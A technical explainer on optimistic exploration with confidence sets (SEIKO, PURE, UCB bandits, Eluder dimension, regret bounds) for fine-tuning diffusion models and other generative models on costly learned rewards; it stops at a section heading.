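# Optimistic exploration with confidence sets when fine-tuning generative models on a learned reward

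## What is learned and what is uncertain when a generative model is tuned to a reward?

Optimistic exploration with confidence sets is a way of fine-tuning a generative model when feedback on its output is expensive. The methods keep every reward function that fits the feedback so far, tune the model as if the most favourable one were true, and then collect new feedback on what the tuned model produces. The principle is decades old in the theory of sequential decisions, and two recent papers apply it to generative models. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm called SEIKO and tests it on images, proteins and small molecules. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general algorithm, PURE, for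 systems whose dynamics and rewards are both unknown.

### The model and its reward

A generative model produces new samples that resemble its training data. Diffusion models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, do this by turning noise into a sample in many small steps. To train one, engineers add noise to real examples in known amounts and have a neural network estimate what they added. To generate, they start from pure noise and let the network take a little of it away at each step. In continuous time the process fits on one line:

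dx = f(t, x) dt + σ(t) dw

Here x is the sample as it is being generated, pure noise at time 0 and a complete image or molecule at time T (some authors count time the other way). The drift f comes from the network and gives the direction in which x moves next. The term σ(t) dw adds fresh noise, whose scale σ(t) is fixed in advance. A computer takes short steps of length δ, and each step adds to x f·δ plus σ√δ times a draw from a standard normal distribution.

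Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, has its own terms for these parts. The dynamics are the rule by which one state leads to the next, which in a diffusion model is the drift. The policy, π, is the rule that chooses actions. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats each denoising step as an action and gives a reward only for the finished sample. In this framing, the generative model is the policy and tuning it means changing its drift, so policy and dynamics overlap.

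A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that a network computes from the text so far. The finished answer corresponds to the finished image or molecule, and a reader's rating of the answer corresponds to the reward.

A pre-trained model produces typical samples, but its users often want something less typical. A chemist, for example, may want a molecule with unusually high activity against some target. The true reward of a sample x, written r(x), is whatever the feedback measures, such as activity in an assay, the brightness of a protein, or a human score. Fine-tuning for reward changes the model's weights so that samples with high r(x) become common. One could instead generate many samples and keep the best, but according to the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues, that works well only if the pre-trained model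 already produces good samples fairly often.

### Why a fitted reward replaces the true one

Each request for the true reward of one sample is a feedback query, and queries are slow, costly or both. In biology, they require wet-lab tests, which are experiments on physical material. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (2025) puts the number of protein sequences a real project can measure at 100 to 1,000. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) used batches of 96 labels because a standard assay plate holds about that many samples. Their starting batch and six further rounds totaled 672 labels.

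Human ratings are cheaper, though the price depends a good deal on the rater and on what is being rated. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human preference label, against one or two cents for a label from another language model. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), each comparison of two answers cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per comparison and finished 2,000 to 3,000 a week, and the whole effort lasted about nine months.

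Suppose a tuning run has to score 100,000 samples. At $1.30 each, the ratings would cost $130,000, and at the Skywork team's pace they would take 33 to 50 weeks. The laboratory would need more than a thousand plates. So practitioners collect a modest number of labels, fit a function r̂ to them, and tune against r̂. They usually fit it by least squares, which picks the function with the smallest total squared error on the labels from some class, such as neural networks of a given shape. The fitted reward costs almost nothing to evaluate. If it is a neural network, it also has a gradient, so the tuning procedure can compute how a small change in the drift would change the score. Language models are tuned in much the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process as collecting human preferences between answers, training a reward model to predict them, and optimising the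 policy against that model while holding it close to where it started.

### Noise and missing data

The fitted reward can be wrong for two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is noise in the labels. A query returns y = r(x) + ε, where ε is a random error, so a second query on the same sample gives a different answer. Human judgement is also noisy in this sense. When two annotators in the study by Banerjee and colleagues judged the same 50 pairs of answers, they agreed on 80% of them for general helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. Averaging repeated labels reduces the noise, but slowly. Zhao and colleagues assume in their theory that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and that each measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The typical error of a single label is then as large as the reward's whole range, and it takes 100 repeats to bring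 the typical error of the average down to 0.1.

The other reason for uncertainty is missing data. Suppose a laboratory has measured one family of proteins a hundred times and has never measured a second. It knows the first family's reward well, but for the second it has only r̂'s extrapolation. Only measurements of the second family would reduce this uncertainty, however many more the laboratory took of the first. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing data epistemic and uncertainty from noise aleatoric.

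The uncertainty width w(x) bounds how far r̂(x) may lie from r(x). Noisier labels make w(x) larger because they constrain the function less tightly. But w(x) shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate around x, while the noise in each new label does not decrease. So w(x), unlike the noise level, indicates where a query would be informative.

### A bandit with two options

Choosing the next query involves a conflict between exploiting, which means choosing what looks best on the data so far, and exploring, which means trying something to learn about it. The simplest problem with this conflict is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sees only the reward of the one it chose.

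Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give a simple example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. Option A always gives a reward of 1/2. Option B gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average, with an expected reward of 3/4. The learner tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far.

With probability 1/4, B's first payment is 0. The averages are then 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the learner takes A. A pays 0.5, its average stays at 0.5, and B's average stays at 0 because the learner never draws from B again. No later event can correct the error. Over 1,000 rounds it costs about 250 units of reward, and over 10,000 rounds about 2,500. (A run of zeros somewhat later can sink B too. Counting those cases, the chance of ending up stuck on A is one third, if ties go to B.)

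Regret is this shortfall in value between the policies tried and the best policy, summed or averaged over the rounds. The stuck learner's summed regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which means it has stopped learning anything useful.

The rule goes wrong because it gives an average of one draw the same standing as an average of a thousand. The repair is to add a margin to each average, wide for options with few trials and narrower as the count grows. The sum is an upper confidence bound (UCB), and the learner takes the option with the highest one. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the margin

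√(2 log T / n)

where T is the number of rounds and n the number of times the learner has tried that option. For T = 1,000 the margin is 3.72 after one trial, 2.63 after two and 0.37 after a hundred.

In the same unlucky start, after one trial of each option, A's bound is 0.5 + 3.72 = 4.22 and B's is 0 + 3.72 = 3.72, so the learner chooses A. That second trial of A cuts its margin to 2.63 and its bound to 3.13, which is below B's, so the learner returns to B in round four. As Slivkins explains, an option's bound can be high because it has given high rewards or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to choose it. If the option then gives a low reward, its margin shrinks and its bound falls.

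At T = 1,000, this caution leads to a regret of at most about 55, as long as the true averages lie within the margins. The chance that they ever fall outside is about two in a million. While they stay inside, B's upper bound never falls below 0.75, so the learner takes A only while A's margin is at least 0.25. This is true for roughly the first 220 trials of A, and each adds a quarter of a unit of regret.

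By comparison, over 1,000 rounds the learner that follows plain averages loses 250 in a bad run and almost nothing in a good one, or around 80 on average. At that length, the margin mainly protects against the bad run. At 10,000 rounds, the ceiling on the cautious learner's regret has risen only to about 74, while the average regret of the learner without the margin is above 800. The advantage grows with the number of queries, so a laboratory with 672 labels can't assume it will see much of it.

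*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points to settings in which following plain averages does well, including some with a very large number of options, where it may be enough that one of many good options still has a high average after its first few draws. Trying a random option every so often would also lead to B being tried again, but it keeps using trials on options that the data have almost ruled out. Foster and Rakhlin prove a regret bound over T trials that grows as T^(2/3) for random trials and roughly as √T for upper confidence bounds.

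### From two options to a class of functions

No laboratory can try every molecule even once, so a table of averages and counts is useless. Labels on some samples have to give information about others, so we assume that the true reward belongs to some class of functions. The confidence set then replaces the margin. Zhao and colleagues define it as all functions in the class whose total squared error on the data is within a fixed amount of the best fit's. That amount is the confidence radius, written c_R for the reward.

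The bandit is a special case. If an option has n labels with average ȳ, the total squared error of a candidate value m exceeds that of the best fit by exactly n(m − ȳ)². The excess is therefore below c_R exactly when m is within √(c_R / n) of the average, and setting c_R = 2 log T gives Slivkins's margin.

Optimism means choosing the policy that is best under the most favourable function in the confidence set. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the general principle as collecting all the environments consistent with the data, then choosing the best action for the most favourable one. PURE adds a second confidence set, of radius c_F, for the dynamics and searches both sets jointly. SEIKO uses the simpler r̂(x) + w(x), the upper confidence bound for a single sample, where w(x) is the exploration bonus.

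Tuning a model to a fitted reward r̂ creates a risk of over-optimisation, which the two-option bandit does not have. Over-optimisation means tuning the model so hard that r̂ keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. It happens because r̂ is least reliable far from the labelled samples, and a model tuned to maximise r̂ drifts towards regions where r̂ overestimates the true reward.

The common restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the tuned model's distribution p away from that of a reference model, usually the pre-trained one, p_pre. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p_pre) over samples from p. If tuning maximises the average fitted reward minus α times this divergence, the ideal result has a simple form:

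p(x) ∝ p_pre(x) · exp(r̂(x)/α)

If two samples were equally likely before tuning and one has a fitted reward higher by α, tuning makes that one about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A sample that the pre-trained model could never produce keeps probability zero, and Uehara and colleagues rely on this to keep SEIKO from generating impossible molecules. But the penalty depends only on distance from the reference model, so it is the same whether r̂ is accurate or badly wrong in the new region.

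### Three procedures

Uehara and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 queries in their protein experiment. Plain reward fitting uses them all at once on samples from the pre-trained model, fits r̂, and tunes against it with no further queries. The two online procedures use them in four rounds of 500. In each round, they sample from the latest model, refit r̂ to all the labels so far, and tune again.

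| Procedure | Where the labels come from | What tuning maximises, apart from any KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward fitting | One batch from the pre-trained model | r̂(x) |
| Greedy online learning | Several batches, each from the latest tuned model | r̂(x), refitted every round |
| Optimistic online learning | Several batches, each from the latest tuned model | r̂(x) + w(x), refitted every round |

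Protein engineers have long used a form of greedy online learning called directed evolution, in which they mutate a protein, keep the best variant and mutate that one in turn. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* likens this to greedy hill climbing, which can get stuck on a local peak much as the unlucky learner got stuck on option A. Greedy online learning can still beat plain reward fitting because it collects new labels on the samples its tuned model produces. Testing whether the bonus w(x) helps therefore requires comparing the optimistic procedure with the greedy one.

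## How do two confidence sets decide which policy is tried next?

In each round, PURE searches the two confidence sets for the most promising policy, runs it once, takes one measurement and recomputes both sets. Zhao and colleagues describe several versions, and the simplest, PURE-base, contains the whole decision rule. The more familiar procedure instead fits a single model of the dynamics and a single reward, then optimises the policy against both.

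### What the learner controls and what it measures

PURE's equation is the one for denoising with an action added:

dx = f(x, u) dt + σ(x, u) dw, where u = π(x)

For a robot arm, the state x might be the joint angles and the action u the motor torques. The drift f is unknown, but σ is known. The learner also chooses the starting distribution q, from which each run draws its first state.

A run lasts from time 0 to time T and earns reward all the way along, at a rate r(x, u) between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its average total:

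V(π, q, f, r) = average over runs of ∫₀ᵀ r(x(t), u(t)) dt

A measurement at time t gives the learner the state x, the action u, a noisy reading y of the reward and a noisy reading v of the drift. Instruments rarely show a drift directly. The learner instead observes the state twice, a short interval Δ apart, and computes

v = (x(t + Δ) − x(t)) / Δ

The noise over that interval is of size σ√Δ, so dividing by Δ leaves f plus an error of size σ/√Δ. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.01, that error has a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate, while Zhao and colleagues assume that the drift never exceeds 1 in length. A longer interval would reduce the noise, but the drift can change during it, in which case v no longer measures the drift at x. Zhao and colleagues list the resulting bias as a limitation but do not quantify it. They also note that paired observations may be impossible when sensors are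 not synchronized.

A procedure that fits one model and one reward could collect exactly the same readings as one that uses two confidence sets, but it would use them differently.

### From squared errors to two sets

Write f′ and r′ for candidate functions. Each has a total squared error on the data so far:

L(f′) = Σ |f′(x, u) − v|²

L(r′) = Σ (r′(x, u) − y)²

The familiar procedure keeps only the best fits, f̂ and r̂. PURE's two confidence sets are:

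F = all f′ in the chosen class with L(f′) ≤ L(f̂) + c_F

R = all r′ in the chosen class with L(r′) ≤ L(r̂) + c_R

Before the first measurement every candidate has an error of zero, so both sets start out as the entire class.

For example, suppose the reward has a single unknown slope, so that r′(x) = θx. The total squared error of slope θ on the labelled samples exceeds that of the best slope θ̂ by exactly (θ − θ̂)² Σxᵢ². With 100 labels, all at x = 1, and c_R = 4, the confidence set contains every slope within 0.2 of θ̂. Rewards in the set therefore differ from the estimate by at most 0.2 at x = 1 but by up to 0.6 at x = 3, because the error in the slope is multiplied by x. The set captures this greater uncertainty away from the labels without a separate measure of it.

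The radius must be large enough to keep the true function in the confidence set. Noise can give a wrong function a smaller squared error than the true one, but Russo and Van Roy bounded the difference in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013). If label errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the chance that a given wrong function's squared error is ever more than 4 log(1/δ) below the true function's is at most δ. For a class of M functions, a radius of 4 log(M/δ) therefore keeps the true function in the set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

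With δ = 0.05, that radius is about 40 for a class of a thousand functions and about 67 for a million, so a richer class increases it surprisingly little. Even at a radius of 40, though, it takes about 440 labels to bring the margin on a single sample, √(c_R / n), down to 0.3. Zeng and Luo's experiment used only about one and a half times that many labels in total.

For infinite classes, such as neural networks with continuous weights, M becomes the number of functions needed to closely approximate every member of the class. Zhao and colleagues give radii of this form for PURE but leave the constants c_F and c_R unspecified, so anyone running PURE would have to choose them by judgement or by trial.

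### The search, the run and the update

PURE then solves one maximisation over four things at once:

(πₙ, qₙ, fₙ, rₙ) = the combination with the highest V(π, q, f′, r′), for f′ in F and r′ in R

The learner runs the policy πₙ from the starting distribution qₙ. It uses the functions fₙ and rₙ, which are usually wrong, only to select πₙ and qₙ. In the familiar procedure, f̂ and r̂ are already fixed, so the learner chooses only the policy and the starting distribution.

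If the truth lies in both sets, the value that PURE computes for its chosen policy is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. Either the chosen policy is that good, or fₙ or rₙ is wrong somewhere along the path it takes. PURE takes its next measurement from that path, so it can correct the error. If a learner uses a single fitted model that undervalues a policy, it doesn't try that policy and so collects no data to correct the mistake, as happened with the bandit learner that relied on plain averages.

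PURE draws a time uniformly between 0 and T, runs the policy, and takes measurements only at that time. The chance of measuring any stretch of the path is therefore proportional to its length, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance where its model is weakest. The rest of the run yields no data, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is wasteful. One of their other versions takes several measurements per run.

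PURE adds the new measurement to the data and recomputes both sets from scratch. The sets tend to shrink, though an excluded candidate can return if it fits later data better than the other candidates do.

After N rounds, PURE outputs one of its N policies at random, even though the later policies rest on more data. It does so because the guarantee limits the average shortfall over all rounds, and therefore the expected shortfall of a randomly chosen round, but does not separately limit that of the last round. For example, if the first 100 of 1,000 policies fall short of the best by 0.3 and the other 900 match it, a random pick falls short by 0.03 on average and has a one in ten chance of being a bad policy. In practice, one would rather spend a few more measurements comparing some late policies.

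### An option that looks bad on the best fit

A choice between two options is enough to show what the second set adds. Option A pays 0.6 for certain. Option B reaches a rare state with probability p, and that state pays b. If B misses the rare state, it pays 0.1. So p stands in for the dynamics and b for the reward, and B is worth

p·b + (1 − p)·0.1

Suppose the data so far are consistent with any p from 0.2 to 0.9 and any b from 0.3 to 0.9, and the best fits are p = 0.5 and b = 0.6.

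| What the learner uses | p | b | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit for both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Optimism about the reward only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Optimism about the dynamics only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Optimism about both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

Only the last learner tries B. The others compare their figure with 0.6 and take A. Because A gives no information about the rare state, they will always keep taking A.

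If the true values are p = 0.8 and b = 0.85, B is worth 0.70, and a learner that stays with A loses 0.1 per round, or 100 over a thousand rounds. The optimistic learner keeps choosing B because its upper bound for B cannot fall below 0.70 while the confidence sets contain the true values.

B may also turn out to be as poor as it looked. If new data shrink the sets to p ≤ 0.6 and b ≤ 0.7, the upper bound on B falls to 0.46 and the learner drops it. The limit on p alone would have been enough, because it lowers the bound to 0.58 even if b could still be as high as 0.9, whereas the limit on b alone leaves the bound at 0.64, too high to rule B out. The learner can therefore drop B while still knowing very little about the reward in the rare state.

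If the best fit was right, each trial of B earns 0.25 less reward than taking A, and a learner that trusted the best fit would have avoided that loss. Optimism about two things also makes more options look worth trying than optimism about one, including many that aren't.

### Where the idea comes from

The joint choice of an action and a favourable model is older than PURE. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári studied rewards that are a weighted sum of an action's known features, with unknown weights. Their algorithm, OFUL, keeps a set of plausible weights around the least-squares estimate and picks the action and plausible weights that together give the highest predicted reward. The set is an interval when there is one feature, as in the slope example, and an ellipsoid when there are more. The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions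 that past actions have covered well and long in the others.

Much of the paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is about getting the size of this set right. The data are not independent, because the learner's past choices depended on earlier noise, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier authors had made errors by overlooking this. Their corrected sets were also smaller than those of the previous best method, and regret improved about tenfold in their experiments. Both algorithms used the same optimistic principle, so how well optimism works in practice depends a good deal on how tight the sets are. This is discouraging for a method whose radii come with unspecified constants.

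Russo and Van Roy allowed any class of bounded reward functions, not just weighted sums. Their learner chooses the action with the highest reward under any function in its confidence set. That set keeps functions whose predictions on past actions are close to those of the best fit, whereas PURE keeps functions whose squared error is close to the best fit's. The two rules give the same set for unrestricted weighted sums but can differ for curved classes.

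A year later, Osband and Van Roy (2014) added the second set in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*. For systems that move in discrete steps, they built one least-squares set for the reward and another for the transitions between states. Their UCRL-Eluder algorithm, given in an appendix, computes the best policy over every pairing of a reward and a transition rule from the two sets. In PURE, Zhao and colleagues carry this search over to continuous time, add the random measurement, and analyze how errors in the drift build up over a run.

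Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) later applied the same construction to learning from human feedback in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. They assume that a person's reaction to a text depends on a hidden state, such as growing irritation, that changes as the person reads. Their algorithm, POR-UCRL, pairs a set of rewards with a set of transitions and plays the policy with the highest value over all reward-transition pairs.

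### OCoRL and its external estimate of uncertainty

*Efficient Exploration in Continuous-time Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Treven, Hübotter and colleagues, 2023) presents OCoRL, the method most similar to PURE. Both are designed for systems that run in continuous time. OCoRL's problem is easier because the motion contains no random noise and OCoRL is given the objective it minimizes. Only the dynamics are uncertain, so in the two-option example OCoRL would be given b at the start.

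OCoRL also builds its set differently, using a separate statistical model that gives a predicted drift m(x, u) and an uncertainty s(x, u) for every state and action. The set contains every function that stays within k·s of m everywhere, for some multiplier k. The guarantee holds only if the true drift stays inside this band in every round. Gaussian processes, which return a mean and a standard deviation at each point, meet that condition for a broad family of smooth functions. For Bayesian neural networks (networks that carry a probability distribution over their weights), Treven and colleagues say that accurate uncertainty estimates are still an open problem and suggest correcting the estimates afterward.

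PURE avoids the hard statistical requirement of supplying m and s. It needs only a class of functions that contains the true one and a way to compute squared errors. Zhao and colleagues present this as a clear advantage, and for the theory it is. But a Gaussian process gives s by a formula, so an OCoRL planner that uses one can calculate the uncertainty at any point directly. Getting the same information from PURE's sets requires searching for the most extreme function that still fits the data, which is computationally hard.

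The two methods also differ in when they measure. Treven and colleagues analyse evenly spaced measurements, which have to become more frequent as learning goes on. With n measurements in the nth run, a hundred runs need 5,050 measurements. Their preferred scheme divides each run into intervals, simulates ahead, and measures where s is largest in each interval. This made little difference on most of their nine test systems but a large one on the Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from a rotating arm. The adaptive scheme ended with an average cost of about 23.6 there, close to the best possible 23.3, while even spacing averaged 315 and varied enormously between trials. PURE's random times are much simpler to implement, but Zhao and colleagues compare PURE with other baselines in their control tasks, so how random times would do on a system like the Furuta pendulum is unknown.

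Treven and colleagues also tested optimism directly by comparing OCoRL with a planner that plans with the mean prediction m. On an ordinary pendulum, OCoRL reduced its cost faster under every measurement scheme. This supports optimism about dynamics, but the evidence comes from one small system with a known cost.

### Why the search is hard for neural networks

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, there is a formula for the most favourable reward of a given action. In the slope example it is θ̂x + |x|·√(c_R / Σxᵢ²), a fitted value plus a bonus. Neural networks have no such formula, and searching numerically raises several problems at once.

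A small change in f′ alters the entire path of a run and every reward along it. To score one combination of policy, drift and reward, the learner has to simulate many runs and average the results. Each time it adjusts f′ or r′ during the search, it also has to check the new version against all the data so far.

That check requires the smallest possible squared error, which network training seldom finds. If training stops at an error 5 above the true minimum, the set admits functions whose errors are up to c + 5 above the minimum. The set is then larger than intended, which leads to extra exploration, but it still contains the true function. Failing to find the most favourable function in the set is worse, because the computed value may then be too low, causing the learner to pass over a good policy for the same reason that the cautious learners passed over B.

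Very flexible networks create another problem, which more computing power would not solve. A large enough network can match all the labels and still give a reward of 1 to any sample it has not seen. If the class contains such functions, every unfamiliar sample looks perfect and the search has no basis for choosing among them. Zhao and colleagues exclude the most extreme functions by assuming that rewards and drifts change at a limited rate from one state to the next.

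Russo and Van Roy write that finding the optimistic action may be "exceptionally difficult". Osband and Van Roy say their joint step is generally intractable even for someone who can find the best policy for any single model. Both papers recommend posterior sampling instead, in which the learner draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. Treven and colleagues assume in their analysis that the maximisation is solved perfectly. Zhao and colleagues also treat it as solved, but they allow for an error of up to ℓ in computing V, which weakens their guarantee by an amount of order ℓ.

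The experiments with PURE do not run the full two-set search. The image-model experiments treated the dynamics as known, and the control tasks treated the reward as known. The search does best when both are unknown, but for PURE that case has so far been studied only in theory.

Other researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, start from a band like OCoRL's and write each candidate as

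f′ = m + k·s·η

where η is a function with values between −1 and 1. The planner then treats η as an extra set of controls, as though it could steer the model's errors in its own favour. An ordinary planning method can handle this, and OCoRL uses the same device. But η needs one number for each dimension of the state. For an arm with three motors and six state variables, the planner has nine controls in place of three. If the state were a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, η alone would have 12,288 components.

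A variant in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) draws several candidate next states from the band at each simulated step and continues from the one with the highest predicted reward. It learns both the dynamics and the reward, but it predicts reward with a single fitted function, so its optimism covers only the dynamics. In the two-option example, it could value B at no more than 0.55 and would never try it.

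*Maximize to Explore* (2023) replaces the hard boundary of the set with a penalty on candidates that fit the data poorly. Its learner maximises the optimistic value minus a multiple of the squared error or a similar loss. This is easier to solve with a standard optimiser because it has one objective and no constraint. When the learner models the dynamics explicitly, it still has to optimise the model and the policy together.

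The most drastic simplification gives up the search over models. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, call the joint problem intractable and propose COMBRL, which plans with a single model, usually the mean prediction, and maximises a weighted sum of reward and uncertainty:

(r + λ·s) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0 this is greedy planning, and a larger λ puts more weight on visiting places where the learner's model is uncertain. Like OCoRL, it assumes the reward is known and needs an external s. SEIKO makes a similar exchange for diffusion models by adding w(x) to the fitted reward.

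A bonus only approximates the search and can be too high or too low. Adding separate bonuses for p and b to B's best-fit value gives 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.70. The joint search gives 0.82 because raising p increases the value more when b is also higher, an effect that separate bonuses omit. If A's value were 0.75, a learner using separate bonuses would wrongly rule B out.

Bonuses for individual samples tend to err the other way, by being too optimistic. All the errors of a candidate r′ count towards the same radius, so it cannot be very favourable everywhere at once. Suppose a policy produces 100 different samples equally often, and the learner has measured each n times. The bonus raises every sample's estimated reward by √(c_R / n), but a single function in the set can raise the average by only a tenth of that.

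## What does the guarantee promise, and at what price?

For the full search over both sets, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how many measurements PURE needs. They describe it as the first such result for continuous-time learning with general classes of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics and the true reward stay in their confidence sets in every round. After N measurements, the policy that PURE returns then falls short of the best one, on average over PURE's random pick, by at most a constant times

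( T·√(d_R c_R) + L·T^(3/2)·e^(KT/2)·√(d_F c_F) ) · √(log N / N)

T is the length of a run, and c_R and c_F are the confidence radii. The Eluder dimensions d_R and d_F measure how hard the two classes are to learn. L and K depend on how sharply the drift, the reward and the policy change from one state to the next.

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of measurements halves it. This is the usual rate for statistical estimates. The other factors determine how large N must be before the bound is useful.

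### How often a class of functions can surprise the learner

Russo and Van Roy introduced the Eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest possible sequence of samples in which every sample is a surprise. A sample is a surprise if some function in the class can be nearly right on all the earlier samples taken together and still be clearly wrong on this one. In a bandit with 50 unrelated options, the dimension is 50 because each option can be a surprise only once.

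Fewer surprises are possible when the rewards in a class are related to each other. One example is the class of rewards r′(x) = θx, where only the slope θ is unknown. A candidate whose slope is wrong by a has a squared error of a²x² at x, so it can look right on the earlier samples and wrong on the new one only if the new x² exceeds the sum of all the earlier x² values. For x between 1 and 3, the longest such sequence has five samples, with x² slightly above 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A sixth would need x² above 16, but x² is at most 9.

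Each new feature adds a direction in which candidates can disagree. For weighted sums of features, Zhao and colleagues show that the dimension grows at most as the square of the number of features, times a logarithm. The number is squared because they count surprises using squared errors, and squaring a weighted sum gives a weighted sum of all the pairwise products. They also count over whole policies instead of single samples, so the relevant error is the average along a policy's path.

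The paper gives no Eluder dimension for neural networks. If a network can match every earlier sample and still take any value on the next one, its Eluder dimension is as large as the number of measurements, and the bound doesn't shrink. The theorem therefore covers general classes of functions but is informative only for those with a small Eluder dimension.

Even then, the bound is weak. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, runs last one unit of time, and the reward is one of a thousand slopes. Then d_R is at most 5 and c_R is about 40. If we set the theorem's unstated constant to 1, the bound after 672 labels is 1.39. This is uninformative, because the reward rate never exceeds 1 and so no policy can fall short by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 250,000 labels. PURE may do far better than its bound, but a laboratory could not use the theorem to decide how many labels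 to buy.

### From a true model in the set to a small gap

The proof has five steps. The first shows that the radii keep the truth in both sets, and the others take this for granted.

The second step uses optimism. PURE's computed value for its chosen policy πₙ is at least the best policy's true value, so the shortfall of πₙ is at most

V(πₙ, qₙ, fₙ, rₙ) − V(πₙ, qₙ, f, r)

This is the imagined value of πₙ minus its real value. The expression no longer contains the best policy, which is useful because the learner can run πₙ but cannot identify the best policy.

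Zhao and colleagues then divide this difference into two parts by applying the imagined reward rₙ to the real path. In the two-option example, PURE valued option B at 0.82, but its real value was 0.70. Combining the real p = 0.8 with the imagined b = 0.9 gives B a value of 0.74. So 0.08 of the excess comes from errors in the imagined path and 0.04 from errors in the imagined reward. In continuous time, the path's share is at most L times the distance between the imagined and real paths, added up over the run. L is the reward's maximum rate of change multiplied by one plus the policy's maximum rate of change.

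The fourth step limits how far the two paths can separate. They start together and receive the same noise, but fₙ differs from f, so they move apart. Once they are apart, the drift differs for that reason too. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, covers quantities whose growth rate is at most a multiple of their own size plus some outside input. Here it gives

average |x̂(t) − x(t)|² ≤ 2e^(Kt) · ∫₀ᵗ average |fₙ − f|² ds

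where x̂ is the imagined path and x the real one. The errors on the right are errors along the real path, which is where PURE takes its measurements.

Finally, the Eluder dimension limits the sum of these errors over all rounds. Each fₙ fits the earlier data to within the confidence radius, and under that condition large errors on the new path can occur only a limited number of times. The squared drift errors of all N rounds add up to at most a multiple of d_F c_F log N, and the squared reward errors to a multiple of d_R c_R log N. These totals barely grow with N, so the typical squared error falls roughly as 1/N, and the shortfall, which depends on its square root, falls roughly as 1/√N.

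### What a longer horizon costs

To reach a given gap, the reward term needs a number of measurements that grows as T², and the dynamics term one that grows as T³·e^(KT). The constant in the exponent is

K = 1 + 2(1 + L_π)²L_f² + (1 + L_π)²L_g²

where L_f, L_g and L_π are the fastest rates at which the drift, the noise scale and the policy can change. (The detailed proof also multiplies the noise part by the number of state variables. The difference disappears if the noise scale is the same in every state, as in a diffusion model.)

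At K = 1, doubling the horizon from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of measurements needed for the reward term by 4 and for the dynamics term by 8·e⁵, or about 1,190. This is the most lenient case, since K = 1 requires a drift that is the same in every state and under every action. With L_f = 0.5, L_π = 1 and a constant noise scale, K is 3, and the same doubling multiplies the measurements for the dynamics term by 26 million.

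Paths can separate this quickly. Suppose the model's drift is wrong by 0.0001 everywhere, and the true drift pushes nearby paths apart at a rate equal to their distance. The model's path and the true path are 0.015 apart after 5 units of time and 2.2 apart after 10. If the true drift instead pulls paths together at the same rate, the two never get more than 0.0001 apart. Both systems have the same L_f and therefore the same bound, which is realistic for the unstable system but far too pessimistic for the stable one.

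Part of the exponent also comes from looseness in the proof. If the drift did not vary at all, paths would separate only in proportion to time, but K would still be 1. Treven and colleagues' bound for OCoRL is exponential too, because errors in the dynamics compound over a run, but its exponent is smaller. For the system with L_f = 0.5 and L_π = 1, lengthening each run from 5 to 10 units of time multiplies the number of runs needed under OCoRL's bound by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, ignoring powers of T. The corresponding factor for PURE is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Zhao and colleagues write that their bound may be vacuous for long horizons.

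The theorem also requires the true functions to belong to the chosen classes. Otherwise, the imagined value of the chosen policy can be lower than the best policy's value, and the optimism step fails. The drift, reward, noise scale and policy must also change at a limited rate. A pass-or-fail test breaks this condition because its reward jumps at the threshold.

The learner must also know the noise level and observe states in pairs, a short interval Δ apart. A smaller Δ reduces the bias, but it raises the variance of each drift measurement, which is proportional to 1/Δ. Because c_F grows with this variance, halving Δ doubles the number of measurements that the dynamics term requires.

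If the learner already knows the dynamics, the dynamics term, which contains the exponential, vanishes. The bound then grows with the horizon only through the factor of T². Whether the learner knows the dynamics matters a great deal for generative models.

### Can a better analysis remove the exponential?

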